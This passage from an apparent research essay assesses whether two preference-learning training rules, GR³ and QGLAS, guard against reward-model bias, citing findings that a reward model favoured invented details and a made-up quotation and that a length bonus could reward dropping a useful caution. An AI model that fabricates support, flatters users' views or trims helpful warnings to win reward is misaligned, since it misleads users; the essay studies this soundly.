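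### Whether the newer training rules pass

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to certify success. GR³, by Li and colleagues, appeared two months before that survey. In their main results, Li and colleagues rightly measure trained models' outputs, but they report only task scores and length, which isn't enough to distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated one.

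QGLAS, which appeared four months after the paper, comes closer to the standard. Weng and colleagues tested trained models from two families, tried three sources of quality scores and used a second judge. But QGLAS doesn't meet the standard either, because they didn't measure confidence or agreement with the user.

Both rules are worth checking because their main open-ended experiments used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the same reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used when confidence rose and accuracy fell. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an audit by Wang and others, in which this reward model favoured answers with invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The fictional noise law is a similar kind of invention.

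Preserving the direction of each update wouldn't necessarily prevent substitution. Suppose two replies about the dog both score above average and give the same advice, but one adds that the asker should check the local rules before threatening a complaint. QGLAS reinforces both, but the reply without the warning gets the bonus because it is shorter, and the bonus grows as their quality scores get closer.
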